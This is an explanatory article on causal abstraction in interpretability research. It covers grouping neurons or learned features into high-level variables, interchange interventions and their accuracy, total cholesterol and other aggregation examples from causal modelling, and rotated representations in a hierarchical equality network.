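# Grouping neurons and learned features into high-level causal variables

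## Neurons, features and the test for a high-level causal variable

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Its behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than rules written by a programmer. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a network gets from input to output in terms a person can follow. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number it computes, but a reader can't learn much from thousands of numbers per layer. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description with a handful of named variables, such as "the carry digit" in an addition or "the country this city is in".

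To connect such a variable to the network, a researcher picks out a group of the network's internal units and claims that together they are the carry digit. This claim is causal. If it is right, forcing the group into the state it has when there is a carry should change the network's answer just as carrying a one changes a sum. Causal abstraction is the mathematical theory that makes the claim precise and provides the standard test for a proposed variable.

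### Activations, neurons and learned features

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, so it has a single value for each input.

A network usually can't be described by listing one concept for each neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (it is "polysemantic"). In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) trace this observation to work on neural networks in the 1980s.

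One reason is that nothing in ordinary training ties a concept to a single neuron. The same paper gives a toy network that receives two yes/no facts, $x_1$ and $x_2$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), and reports whether both are true. Its two hidden neurons compute roughly $0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2$ and $-0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$. Each neuron reacts to both facts because the network stores them along tilted axes, but the pair loses no information. The output unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ as a weighted sum of the two neurons and checks whether the result is 2. Another reason, which many interpretability researchers find plausible, is that a network may need to keep track of more concepts than a layer has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons.

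Researchers therefore often work with learned features instead of neurons. A learned feature is a direction in the activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) or a unit extracted from the activations by some method. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. Its encoder turns a layer's activation vector into a much longer list of features, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises the rebuilding error and the total size of the features, so that only a few features are active on each input. The rebuilding is never perfect in practice, so the features describe the layer only approximately. Other methods rotate the coordinates without changing their number. One of these, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation from the causal test.

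A feature is often easier to interpret than a neuron, but one feature doesn't necessarily match one concept. So features may need grouping too, and the definitions below apply to both, though they are easiest to follow with neurons.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of its parents. Take the task of adding three digits, and suppose that someone doing it adds the first two and then adds the third. As a causal model, which will be the high-level model $H$, this has three input variables $x$, $y$ and $z$, and three rules:

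$$S = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad T = S + w.$$

$S$ is the intermediate sum, $w$ holds the third digit until it is needed, and $T$ is the total. With the inputs (1, 2, 3), the rules give $S = 3$, $w = 3$ and $T = 6$. $\mathrm{Solve}(H)$ denotes this complete list of values, including the inputs.

An intervention replaces the rule for one or more variables with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. Setting $S$ to 9 while the inputs remain (1, 2, 3) gives $T = 9 + 3 = 12$. $S$ is no longer the sum of $x$ and $y$, so its effect can be separated from the effects of whatever normally changes with it.

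A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the neurons, and its weights and activation functions determine how they affect one another. Networks are unusually well suited to causal analysis. Geiger and colleagues point out that anyone who has a network can measure and set its neurons exactly, whereas scientists who study brains, weather or economies cannot do this with their small-scale variables.

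*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines by hand a small network that does the three-digit addition, which will serve as the low-level model $L$. Ten input neurons represent each digit. For the digit 4, the neuron for 4 holds 1 and the other nine hold 0. The weights set the three hidden neurons to $h_1 = x + y$, $h_2 = z$ and $h_3 = x + y$. The output neuron computes $h_1 + h_2$ and gives $h_3$ a weight of zero, so $h_3$ does not affect the output.

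### When two descriptions agree

Comparing the network with the three-rule model requires two maps. The state map $\tau$ turns a complete list of neuron values into a complete list of high-level values. The intervention map $\omega$ turns an intervention on neurons into an intervention on high-level variables. For example, it turns "hold $h_1$ at 9" into "hold $S$ at 9".

The two models agree if the order of translating and intervening makes no difference. A researcher can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting neuron values with $\tau$. Alternatively, the researcher can translate the intervention with $\omega$ first, carry it out on the high-level model, and let that run. Both routes must arrive at the same high-level values, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers:

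$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L^{i})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H^{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $L^{i}$ is the network under the intervention $i$, and $H^{\omega(i)}$ is the high-level model under the translated intervention. For $H$ to be an exact transformation of $L$, the equation must hold for every intervention $i$ considered. In addition, $\tau$ must reach every high-level state, and $\omega$ must reach every high-level intervention considered. Finally, $\omega$ must respect inclusion, meaning that if one intervention on the network extends another by fixing more neurons, its translation must extend the other's translation.

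In the adding network, let $i$ fix the input neurons to the patterns for 1, 2 and 3 and hold $h_1$ at 9. The network then computes $h_2 = 3$, $h_3 = 3$ and an output of 12, and $\tau$ translates the resulting state to $S = 9$, $w = 3$, $T = 12$. In the high-level model, $\omega(i)$ sets the inputs to (1, 2, 3) and $S$ to 9, and the three rules give $w = 3$ and $T = 12$, which matches the translated state. The neuron $h_3$ still holds the old sum, 3, but this does not affect the match because $\tau$ does not depend on $h_3$.

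Both maps may be partial, meaning they leave some cases undefined. For example, if the input neurons for 4 and 7 are both on, the pattern encodes no digit, so $\tau$ assigns it no value.

### Groups that do not overlap, and a group for the rest

So far, $\tau$ could compute $S$ from neurons scattered across the network and $w$ from some of the same neurons. A constructive abstraction rules out this sharing. It is an exact transformation that divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, with one non-empty group for each high-level variable and one possibly empty group for the rest. The value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. The map $\omega$ then covers only interventions that set whole groups. Setting only part of a group, or anything in the leftover group, has no high-level meaning.

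In the adding network, the groups are the ten input neurons for each digit, $\{h_1\}$ for $S$, $\{h_2\}$ for $w$, and the output neuron for $T$. The leftover group is $\{h_3\}$. This grouping reduces the 34 neurons to six variables, and Geiger and colleagues prove that the result is an abstraction.

The leftover group can include neurons that do something, as long as ignoring them does not make the predictions wrong. Suppose we change the output weights to ½ for $h_1$, 1 for $h_2$ and ½ for $h_3$. The network still adds correctly, since the two copies of the sum now contribute half each. But holding $h_1$ at 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) gives 4.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 9, where the high-level model predicts 12. The variable $S$ now needs the group $\{h_1, h_3\}$, and with both neurons at 9 the output is 12 again. The groups depend on how the rest of the network uses the neurons and can't be determined from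 the neurons' contents alone, since $h_3$ holds $x + y$ in both versions.

Geiger and colleagues separate three operations that turn a network into its abstraction: dropping the neurons that belong to no group, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish. The third is easy to get wrong, and their own example has a problem. The example is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers $a$ and $b$. One hidden neuron holds $a - b$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for $b - a$, a third holds $a + b$, and the output is half the sum of the three. They merge the first two neurons into one variable and then reduce its values to yes or no, depending on whether $a$ is at least as large as $b$. The reduced model outputs $a$ for yes and $b$ for no.

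This is correct for every ordinary run but fails under an intervention. On the inputs (5, 3), the two neurons hold 2 and 0, which translates to "yes". Putting those values into a run on (1, 4) makes the network output half of 2 + 0 + 5, or 3.5, while the yes/no model predicts 1. The pair does make a good variable if it keeps its numerical values, because the output depends on the size of the difference, not only its sign.

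### From causal statistics to neural networks

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced exact transformations to define when two causal models are consistent descriptions of the same system. A transformation is exact if, after each permitted intervention, the translated low-level variables have the same probability distribution as the high-level variables have after the matching intervention. They offered no criterion for choosing among several exact transformations of one model, which is also a problem for neural networks.

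In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018; AAAI 2019), Beckers and Halpern objected that the definition is too permissive. They gave an example of two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other. In the summary given by *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), their criticism is that the choice of probabilities and permitted interventions can hide significant differences between models. Beckers and Halpern first proposed "uniform" transformations, which require that for any distribution over the low-level model, some distribution over the high-level model makes the match exact. Their "strong" abstraction also requires that every intervention on the high-level variables be permitted, and their constructive abstraction further requires that the low-level variables divide into groups. Some exact transformations are not constructive, but they conjectured that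 strong abstraction more or less implies this grouping. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still describes this as a conjecture.

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks, where probabilities are unnecessary because a network computes the same result each time it gets the same input. Their 2025 paper addressed a common limitation, which is that learned features overlap in the neurons they use, so no division of the neurons can separate them. It first re-describes the layer in new coordinates, using a map that loses no information, and then forms the groups in those coordinates.

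### Swapping one intermediate sum

In a hand-built network, a researcher knows which value of $h_1$ represents 9. If a group of 200 neurons in a trained network represents $S$, some pattern of 200 numbers represents 9, but researchers don't know in advance which one. The interchange intervention solves this by copying the pattern from a run in which $S$ is 9.

The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. Geiger and colleagues use (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the high-level model, the source gives $S = 4 + 5 = 9$. Putting that value into the base run, where the third digit is still 3, changes the total from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter runs the source input and records the activations of the group that is supposed to carry $S$. The experimenter then runs the base input, overwrites the group's activations with the recorded ones, lets the later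 layers recompute, and checks whether the output is 12, as it should be if the group carries $S$.

If the network does output 12, the group carried something from the source run that later layers used. It did not carry everything, because then the answer would have been the source's own total, 15. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a quantity off the activations, cannot show that later layers use that quantity. A probe for $x + y$ would succeed perfectly on $h_3$ in the original adding network, even though $h_3$ has no influence on the output and swapping it leaves the answer at 6.

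But a single output of 12 is not enough to show that the group carries $x + y$. Each source digit here is 3 more than the corresponding base digit, so transferring any two digits raises the total by 6. A group carrying $x + z$ would also give 12. Stanford AI Lab's walk-through of the method uses a better pair, with (1, 3, 5) as the base and the same source. The expected outputs under different hypotheses are as follows.

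| What the swapped group carries | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 9 |
| x only | 9 | 12 |
| y only | 9 | 11 |
| z only | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

Only $x + y$ gives 14 in the second column of outputs, so success there rules out every rival in the table. That success would still be only what Stanford AI Lab calls "a piece of evidence", because the network might treat other inputs differently.

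Success on every pair shows that the group affects the output only through the sum $x + y$, but not that the network computes that sum at the chosen location. For example, a network could copy $x$ and $y$ into two separate hidden neurons and add all three digits only at the output. Swapping the two neurons together would still give the right answer every time, and the three-rule model would be a valid constructive abstraction, with $\tau$ adding the two neurons' values.

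The 2021 paper includes another adding network, which fails the test. It also has three hidden neurons: one holds $x + y$, one holds $x + y + z$ and one holds $z$. Only the second feeds the output, and the network always adds correctly. But with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping any group that contains the second neuron gives 15, and swapping any other group gives 6. No group gives 12, the sum of the source's $x + y$ and the base's $z$. The description "first add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$" is therefore false of this network, even though a probe would find $x + y$ and $z$ in its hidden neurons.

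### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of tested pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's prediction:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{tested pairs on which the two outputs agree}}{\text{all tested pairs}}.$$

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. With different inputs it is a stricter measure. The network that routes everything through $x + y + z$ has a task accuracy of 100%, but over randomly drawn pairs of inputs its IIA for $S$ is at most 10%. (That is how often the base and the source share a third digit, in which case the wrong kind of swap gives the right total by luck.)

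An IIA score needs a baseline. The sum $x + y$ is the same for base and source in 6.7% of random input pairs. The high-level model predicts no change for these pairs, so an idle neuron like $h_3$ gets them right. For a yes/no variable that is "yes" half the time, an idle neuron scores at least 50% in a network that does its task perfectly. A score of 60% would therefore be strong evidence in the first case but very weak evidence in the second.

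Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT*, a paper on finding the right neurons faster, that high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs evaluated but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. There are several separate reasons for this.

The most obvious is sampling. The exact condition covers every intervention in the domain of $\omega$. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check one by one, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check them all. Rare exceptions are easy to miss even with three digits. If an adding network handled the input (9, 9, 9) differently from all others, about 0.2% of the pairs could fail the condition, and a test on 1,000 random pairs would miss all of them roughly one time in seven.

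IIA also compares only outputs, whereas the exact condition compares all the variables. Suppose someone adds a variable $P = x \times y$ to the high-level model, lets nothing depend on it, and assigns it the idle neuron $h_3$. Swapping $P$ never changes the high-level total and swapping $h_3$ never changes the network's output, so IIA for $P$ is 100% on all million pairs. Yet $h_3$ does not represent the product. It holds 5 both for the digits 1 and 4, whose product is 4, and for 2 and 3, whose product is 6, so no state map can recover $P$ from it. The example is artificial, but in general, the less a variable affects the output, the less evidence IIA provides about it.

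Trained networks nearly always score below 100%, and the average doesn't show how the failures are distributed across inputs. Suppose IIA is 90% over all ordered pairs of 1,000 inputs. If the failures all involve the same 50 or so inputs, the high-level model is exactly right about the outputs for the other 950. If they are scattered at random, the largest set of inputs on which every swap works would contain only a few dozen.

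In 2021, Geiger and colleagues measured the size of the largest fully consistent set. The network's task was to judge whether one English sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations, and a version of the language model BERT, further trained on such pairs, reached 88.5% accuracy on new ones. One candidate high-level variable was the logical relation between the object noun phrases of the two sentences. For each candidate location in the network, the researchers ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions. To exclude trivial successes, they required at least one pair in the subset for which the swap should change the answer. For almost all of the variables they tried, they found consistent subsets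 that they considered significant in size, and much smaller ones in a weaker network with only 46% accuracy. Probes suggested that the noun-phrase relation was present at nearly every location examined, but the swaps identified only a few where the network used it. This is decent evidence for a partial abstraction, and the researchers claim only that their reading of what a location represents holds on the consistent subset.

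Finally, researchers usually choose the group by looking for a high score, and the more groups they try, the more likely one is to do well by accident. Chang and colleagues guard against this by choosing neurons on one set of pairs and reporting IIA on another, as any careful test should. Testing on new pairs does not help, however, when the search allows too much freedom in how to read the activations. If a layer can be re-described without restriction, even a network with random weights can be made to match almost any algorithm.

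## Total cholesterol: a sum whose effect depends on its parts

The simplest way to combine several quantities into one variable is to add them. Whether the sum works as a causal variable depends on the effects of its parts. Researchers who study causal models often illustrate this with total cholesterol, an example with only two low-level variables and their sum.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes hypothetical researchers who recommend low-cholesterol diets after finding that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease. Unknown to them, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Low-cholesterol diets differ in the proportions of the two, so experiments with different diets give different results. The paper calls an intervention ambiguous if setting a variable to a value does not determine the values of the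 underlying variables that affect the outcome.

### Same total, different risk

Raising total cholesterol by 10 has no single effect on the risk of heart disease, because the effect depends on how much LDL and HDL each change. As an invented example, let $L$ and $H$ be the amounts of LDL and HDL, and let the risk be $2L - H$ on an arbitrary scale. The risk rises by 20 if the whole increase is LDL and falls by 10 if it is all HDL. If LDL rises by $d$ and HDL by $10 - d$, the risk changes by $2d - (10 - d) = 3d - 10$, which is zero when $d = 10/3$. Raising LDL by 20 and lowering HDL by 10 also adds 10 to the total, but it raises the risk by 50.

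Spirtes and Scheines use high and low levels instead of amounts, and probabilities instead of a risk score. They give two versions of the example, both hypothetical:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease, first version | Chance of heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

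In the first version, setting total cholesterol to Medium gives a 0.1 or 0.8 chance of heart disease, depending on which HDL and LDL levels produce that total. In the example population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% independently have high LDL, so the overall rate of heart disease is about 0.48. The same intervention on the total could therefore cut the rate to about a fifth of its original value or raise it by two thirds.

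Spirtes and Scheines accept several ways to report the effect of setting total cholesterol to Medium: giving both numbers, averaging them using prior probabilities for the underlying variables, or saying "can't tell". They object to giving one of the numbers as if it were the only one, and point out that a randomised trial would do this. If everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug, the trial measures the effect of changing total cholesterol the way that drug does, and nothing in the data indicates that another drug with the same effect on the total would have had a different effect on the heart.

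Ambiguity can also cause errors in algorithms that infer causal relations from observational data. The example includes another illness, Disease 1, whose probability is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL. Suppose the researchers measure total cholesterol and the illnesses but not HDL or LDL. An algorithm that assumes every intervention is unambiguous will infer that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. This is wrong, because raising the total through HDL makes Disease 1 much more likely. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity will instead report that the effect can't be determined.

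### When the sum is enough

If the effect on some outcome is linear, $aL + bH$, then replacing an amount $t$ of HDL with the same amount of LDL keeps the total $L + H$ the same but changes the effect by $(a - b)t$. If the effect depends only on the total, this change must be zero for every $t$, so $a = b$. Conversely, if $a = b$, the effect is $a(L + H)$, which depends only on the total. The invented risk score has $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, so it fails this condition. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) reach the same condition in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, using a model with two causes that have separate effects. Setting the causes to (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives the same sum, and a consistent model of the sums exists only if the two coefficients are equal.

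In the table's second version, both routes to a Medium total give a 0.3 chance of heart disease, so total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on Disease 1 still depends on the route, because only HDL affects that disease. Total cholesterol can therefore be a good variable in a model that contains only heart disease but a bad one if the model also includes Disease 1.

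If the coefficients are unrelated numbers, equal effects would be a coincidence. Causal inference algorithms commonly rely on the "faithfulness" assumption that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines have to modify it to allow for totals whose parts have equal effects. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), it is highly plausible that the requirement of equal effects fails in many social science studies that estimate effects with instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside source of variation in the treatment.

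Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) are more pessimistic still in *Phenomenological Causality*. They think the effect of changing an everyday aggregate often depends so much on how someone changes it that it is hard to find even a weak consistency condition that holds. In their toy model, $X_1$ influences $Y_1$ while $Y_2$ influences $X_2$, and the aggregates are the averages of the two $X$s and of the two $Y$s. Raising the $X$ average through $X_1$ changes the $Y$ average, but raising it through $X_2$ does not. Raising the $Y$ average through $Y_2$ changes the $X$ average. So even the direction of causation between the two averages depends on which variable someone changes.

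Sometimes, though, a symmetry guarantees equality. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a law that needs the votes of two branches of government. Swapping the two votes never changes the outcome, so "first yes, second no" and "first no, second yes" can share a value, and the number of yes votes is a good variable. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* proves that replacing two groups of variables in a linear model with their averages is an exact transformation, provided the permitted interventions set whole groups at once. In such a model, the average of the first group is enough only if each of its members has the same total effect on the second group, which is the condition $a = b$ again.

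### The equal-effects condition

For models that are not linear, the requirement is that all low-level values that translate to one high-level value must have the same downstream effect. Xia and Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition. Let $v$ and $v'$ be two low-level states that the state map $\tau$ sends to the same high-level state, and let $u$ stand for background factors outside the model, such as chance. Let $F_i(v, u)$ be the values that the low-level rules give to the variables in group $i$ when they take their inputs from $v$ and $u$, and let $\tau_i$ be the part of $\tau$ that translates group $i$. The condition is

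$$\tau(v) = \tau(v') \;\Rightarrow\; \tau_i\big(F_i(v, u)\big) = \tau_i\big(F_i(v', u)\big) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and every group } i.$$

The two low-level states may still lead to different low-level results, as long as $\tau$ translates those results to the same high-level value. Xia and Bareinboim prove that there is a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one about observations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different) if and only if the condition holds for the low-level model or for another model that gives all the same probabilities.

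The cholesterol example shows that the fault can lie in the state map and not in the choice of variables to group. A person gets heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, except that chance reverses the outcome 10% of the time. The sum fails because it merges the two ways of having exactly one high level, which give probabilities of heart disease of 0.9 and 0.1. The difference, LDL minus HDL, groups the same variables, $\{\text{LDL}, \text{HDL}\}$, but works because it merges only "both low" with "both high", and each of those gives 0.1.

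Using the difference between LDL and HDL does not always work either. In the first version of Spirtes and Scheines's table, "both low" gives 0.4 and "both high" gives 0.3, so merging them would also break the condition. A safer procedure is to start from the effects. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2015) sort the low-level states into classes with the same causal effect and use the classes as the values of the high-level variable. For heart disease in the first version, this puts each of the four combinations in its own class, so no simplification is possible. In the second version, it produces three classes, which are the three levels of total cholesterol. In Xia and Bareinboim's model, it produces only two, "LDL high and HDL low" and everything else. But someone has to know the effects first. Xia and Bareinboim prove that without any information about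 the effects, the only choice guaranteed to satisfy the condition is to merge no values.

Researchers who don't need counterfactuals can use a weaker condition, which Xia and Bareinboim also define. It requires only that merged values give the same probabilities under intervention, not the same outcome for each setting of the background factors. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, but the first cures exactly the patients the second doesn't. Merging the drugs into a single value, "treated", still predicts the cure rate correctly, but it loses the information that the other drug would have cured an uncured patient.

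A modeller can also easily avoid total cholesterol's inconsistent effect by restricting the permitted interventions, because exact transformations require equal effects only among those. If the modeller permits only interventions on LDL, the total may have a consistent effect, but the model can't be used to predict the effect of any drug that changes HDL.

### Two summaries of the same votes

A high-level description can satisfy the equal-effects condition without being a constructive abstraction, which requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level one. In Xia and Bareinboim's example, the CEO, Alice, and two vice presidents, Bob and Charlie, vote on policies as members of a company board. Two summary variables both depend on every vote, so the votes can't be divided between them.

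Suppose the first summary, $M$, records whether a majority voted yes, and the second, $U$, records whether the vote was unanimous. The company adopts a policy whenever $M$ is yes, and the newspapers report a split board whenever $U$ is no. Any two voting patterns with the same $M$ and $U$ then have the same consequences, so nothing like the cholesterol problem arises. But $M$ depends on the votes of Alice, Bob and Charlie, which leaves no votes for $U$.

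This matters when someone intervenes on only one summary. Setting $M$ to yes should leave $U$ at the value it would have had anyway. If all three members were going to vote no, $U$ is yes, and setting $M$ to yes without changing $U$ requires switching all three votes. If one member was going to vote yes, $U$ is no, and the same intervention requires switching exactly one of the other two votes. No fixed setting of the votes works in both cases, so "set $M$ to yes" does not correspond to holding some group of low-level variables at chosen values.

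Merging the two summaries into one variable, the number of yes votes (0 to 3), fixes this. That number determines both $M$ and $U$, and its group is all three votes. The merged description is a constructive abstraction of the model, but "majority" and "unanimity" are no longer separate variables that can be changed one at a time.

### Specifying how the total changes

Researchers sometimes have to use an aggregate that breaks the equal-effects condition. Policy debates, for example, are about employment rates and total sales, which may not be practical to split into components. Zhu and colleagues define an intervention on an aggregate as setting it to a value and specifying a probability distribution over low-level states that have that value. Once a researcher has specified the distribution, the intervention has a definite effect.

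They illustrate this with two identical shops that sell the same two products. Sales of the two products vary independently, and the owners want to know how total revenue responds to the total number of items sold. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the first product costs 10 and the second costs 2, and that their sales vary equally. In past records from either shop, revenue then rises by an average of 6 for each extra item sold. The owner of shop A changes the total by reproducing the mix of products that normally goes with each total, and finds that an extra item brings in an average of 6. The owner of shop B doesn't intervene on the first product's sales and changes the total by adjusting the advertising for the second, so each extra item brings in 2.

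The second owner would probably conclude that the past data were confounded, meaning that the relation between total sales and revenue was partly due to something other than the effect of one on the other. Yet there is no confounding at the level of individual products. Zhu and colleagues also show that, with a suitable choice of distribution, aggregates can look unconfounded although the low-level variables are confounded. So both the size of an aggregate's effect and whether it can be learned from observational data depend on how the aggregate is changed.

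Their positive result generalises what shop A did. Zhu and colleagues call an intervention natural if it draws low-level states with the frequencies they normally have at the chosen total. Defining such a macro-intervention doesn't require knowing how the individual parts work. If the low-level cause and effect are unconfounded, the intervention's effect equals the relation in the observational data. In the first version of the cholesterol example, about 73% of people with a Medium total have high LDL and 27% have high HDL. A natural intervention that sets the total to Medium therefore gives a chance of heart disease of $0.73 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.1$, or about 0.61.

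This answer holds only for that population. If 60% of people had high HDL instead of 20%, with everything else the same, the share of people with a Medium total who have high LDL would drop to about 31%, and the same calculation would give a heart disease rate of about 0.32. A Medium total raises heart disease above the overall rate of 0.48 in the original population but lowers it very slightly from the overall rate of 0.33 in the new one, although LDL and HDL affect the heart exactly as before. Zhu and colleagues accept this dependence on context as a drawback of their approach, and admit that natural interventions can be expensive to carry out. A retailer with thousands of shampoos would have to draw a sales figure for each one from the right joint distribution and then bring those sales about.

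With more than two aggregates, "natural" also becomes ambiguous. Suppose one aggregate affects a second, which affects a third. An intervention on the second could use the low-level states that are normal for its new value alone, or for that value given the current value of the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two interventions have the same effect on the third aggregate only if the first carries no further information about the third once the second is known. Otherwise the high-level model needs an arrow from the first aggregate to the third.

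### Building the lost information into the model

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) drops the equal-effects condition and changes what a high-level model may contain. Its example has two insurance companies and three plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under the first and third plans, but only 10% under the second. The first two are cheap and the third is expensive, and an analyst wants to record only "cheap" or "expensive". "Cheap" then covers both a good plan and a very bad one, just as a Medium total covered two very different risks.

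Their solution, called a projected abstraction, splits the plan into a visible price category and a hidden random variable that records which cheap plan it is. The rule for approvals can still use the hidden variable. Setting the plan to "cheap" in the high-level model then corresponds to choosing randomly between the two cheap plans in the low-level model, in the proportions that each company normally provides them. When the first company provides a cheap plan, it is the good one 80% of the time, so the chance of approval is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. For the second company, it is the good one only 20% of the time, so the chance of approval is 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the low-level model on every high-level question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, once each high-level intervention is matched to a random choice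 of this kind.

In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so once the plan is fixed, it makes no difference who sold it. In the high-level model, the company still matters after the plan is fixed at "cheap", so the causal graph needs an extra arrow from company to approval. A reader could easily think this arrow means one company is more generous with claims, when it only reflects the plans each company tends to sell.

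The modeller also has to choose the lottery's odds. Xia and Bareinboim recommend the usual shares but acknowledge that many other distributions are possible, and different ones give different high-level models. Equal odds, for example, would give 0.5 for both companies. The recommended odds come from current behaviour, so they can go out of date. If the second company swapped the shares of its two cheap plans, its "effect of a cheap plan" would rise from 0.26 to 0.74 without any change to the plans themselves.

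## The hierarchical equality network: variables spread across neurons

LDL and HDL are separate substances, so a drug can in principle change one without the other, but two high-level variables may share every neuron in a layer. Changing whole neurons then cannot alter one variable without disturbing the other. The best-known demonstration uses a small network that compares two pairs of objects.

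### The task and three candidate models

The input is four objects, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and the network has to compute

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If we number the objects, (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3, 4) are True and (1, 2, 3, 3) is False. Psychologists use the task to test relational reasoning because its last step compares two relations.

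In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons each. In the smaller version, each object was a list of four random numbers. Each hidden neuron computed a weighted sum of its inputs and replaced negative results with zero. After 1.92 million training examples, the networks made no mistakes, even on objects that weren't in the training data, so memorising particular objects can't explain their success.

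The first candidate high-level model has two intermediate variables. $A$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 otherwise, $B$ does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the output is True if $A = B$. The second candidate has only $A$, so its output rule must also compare $x_3$ and $x_4$. The third has one intermediate variable, which holds the object $x_1$, and its output rule does all the comparisons.

All three models give the right answer on every input, so only interventions can tell them apart. For example, the base (1, 2, 3, 4) and the source (5, 5, 6, 6) both have the answer True. Copying $A$ from the source makes the left pair count as equal while the right pair is still unequal, so the first two models predict False. Copying $x_1$ gives (5, 2, 3, 4), for which the answer is still True.

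More than one of the candidates can be true of the same network. If the first describes a network exactly, so does the second, which is the same model without $B$ as a separate variable. A network that kept copies of all four objects until its last step would fit all three, because an experimenter could set $A$ by replacing the copies of $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. The third model is mainly useful for checking how far the computation has progressed at a given layer.

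### Two neurons that share two variables

Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes $A$ and $B$ like this:

$$n_1 = \frac{A + B}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt 2}.$$

No information is missing, since $A = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $B = (n_1 - n_2)/\sqrt 2$. In the example above, the base has $A = B = 0$, so both neurons hold 0. The source has $A = B = 1$, so its neurons hold $\sqrt 2$ and 0. An experimenter who wants to copy only $A$ has these options:

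| What the experimenter swaps | $n_1, n_2$ afterwards | $A$ | $B$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0,\ 0$ | 0 | 0 | True |
| $n_1$ | $\sqrt 2,\ 0$ | 1 | 1 | True |
| $n_2$ | $0,\ 0$ | 0 | 0 | True |
| Both neurons | $\sqrt 2,\ 0$ | 1 | 1 | True |
| The combination $(n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt 2$ | $1/\sqrt 2,\ 1/\sqrt 2$ | 1 | 0 | False |

Swapping $n_1$ changes both variables and swapping $n_2$ changes neither, so no group of neurons gives the predicted answer. If the source instead has $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, swapping $n_1$ alone leaves the layer with $A = B = \tfrac12$, a state that no input produces.

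The last row of the table works because it changes the coordinates before swapping. Multiplying the two neurons by

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives new coordinates $y_1 = A$ and $y_2 = B$. The experimenter copies $y_1$ from the source, keeps $y_2$ from the base, and multiplies by the inverse of $R$ to get back to neurons. Both neurons have changed, but only $A$ has. $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, which means that it preserves lengths and angles and that its transpose undoes it. (This one also includes a reflection, but researchers usually call all such matrices rotations.)

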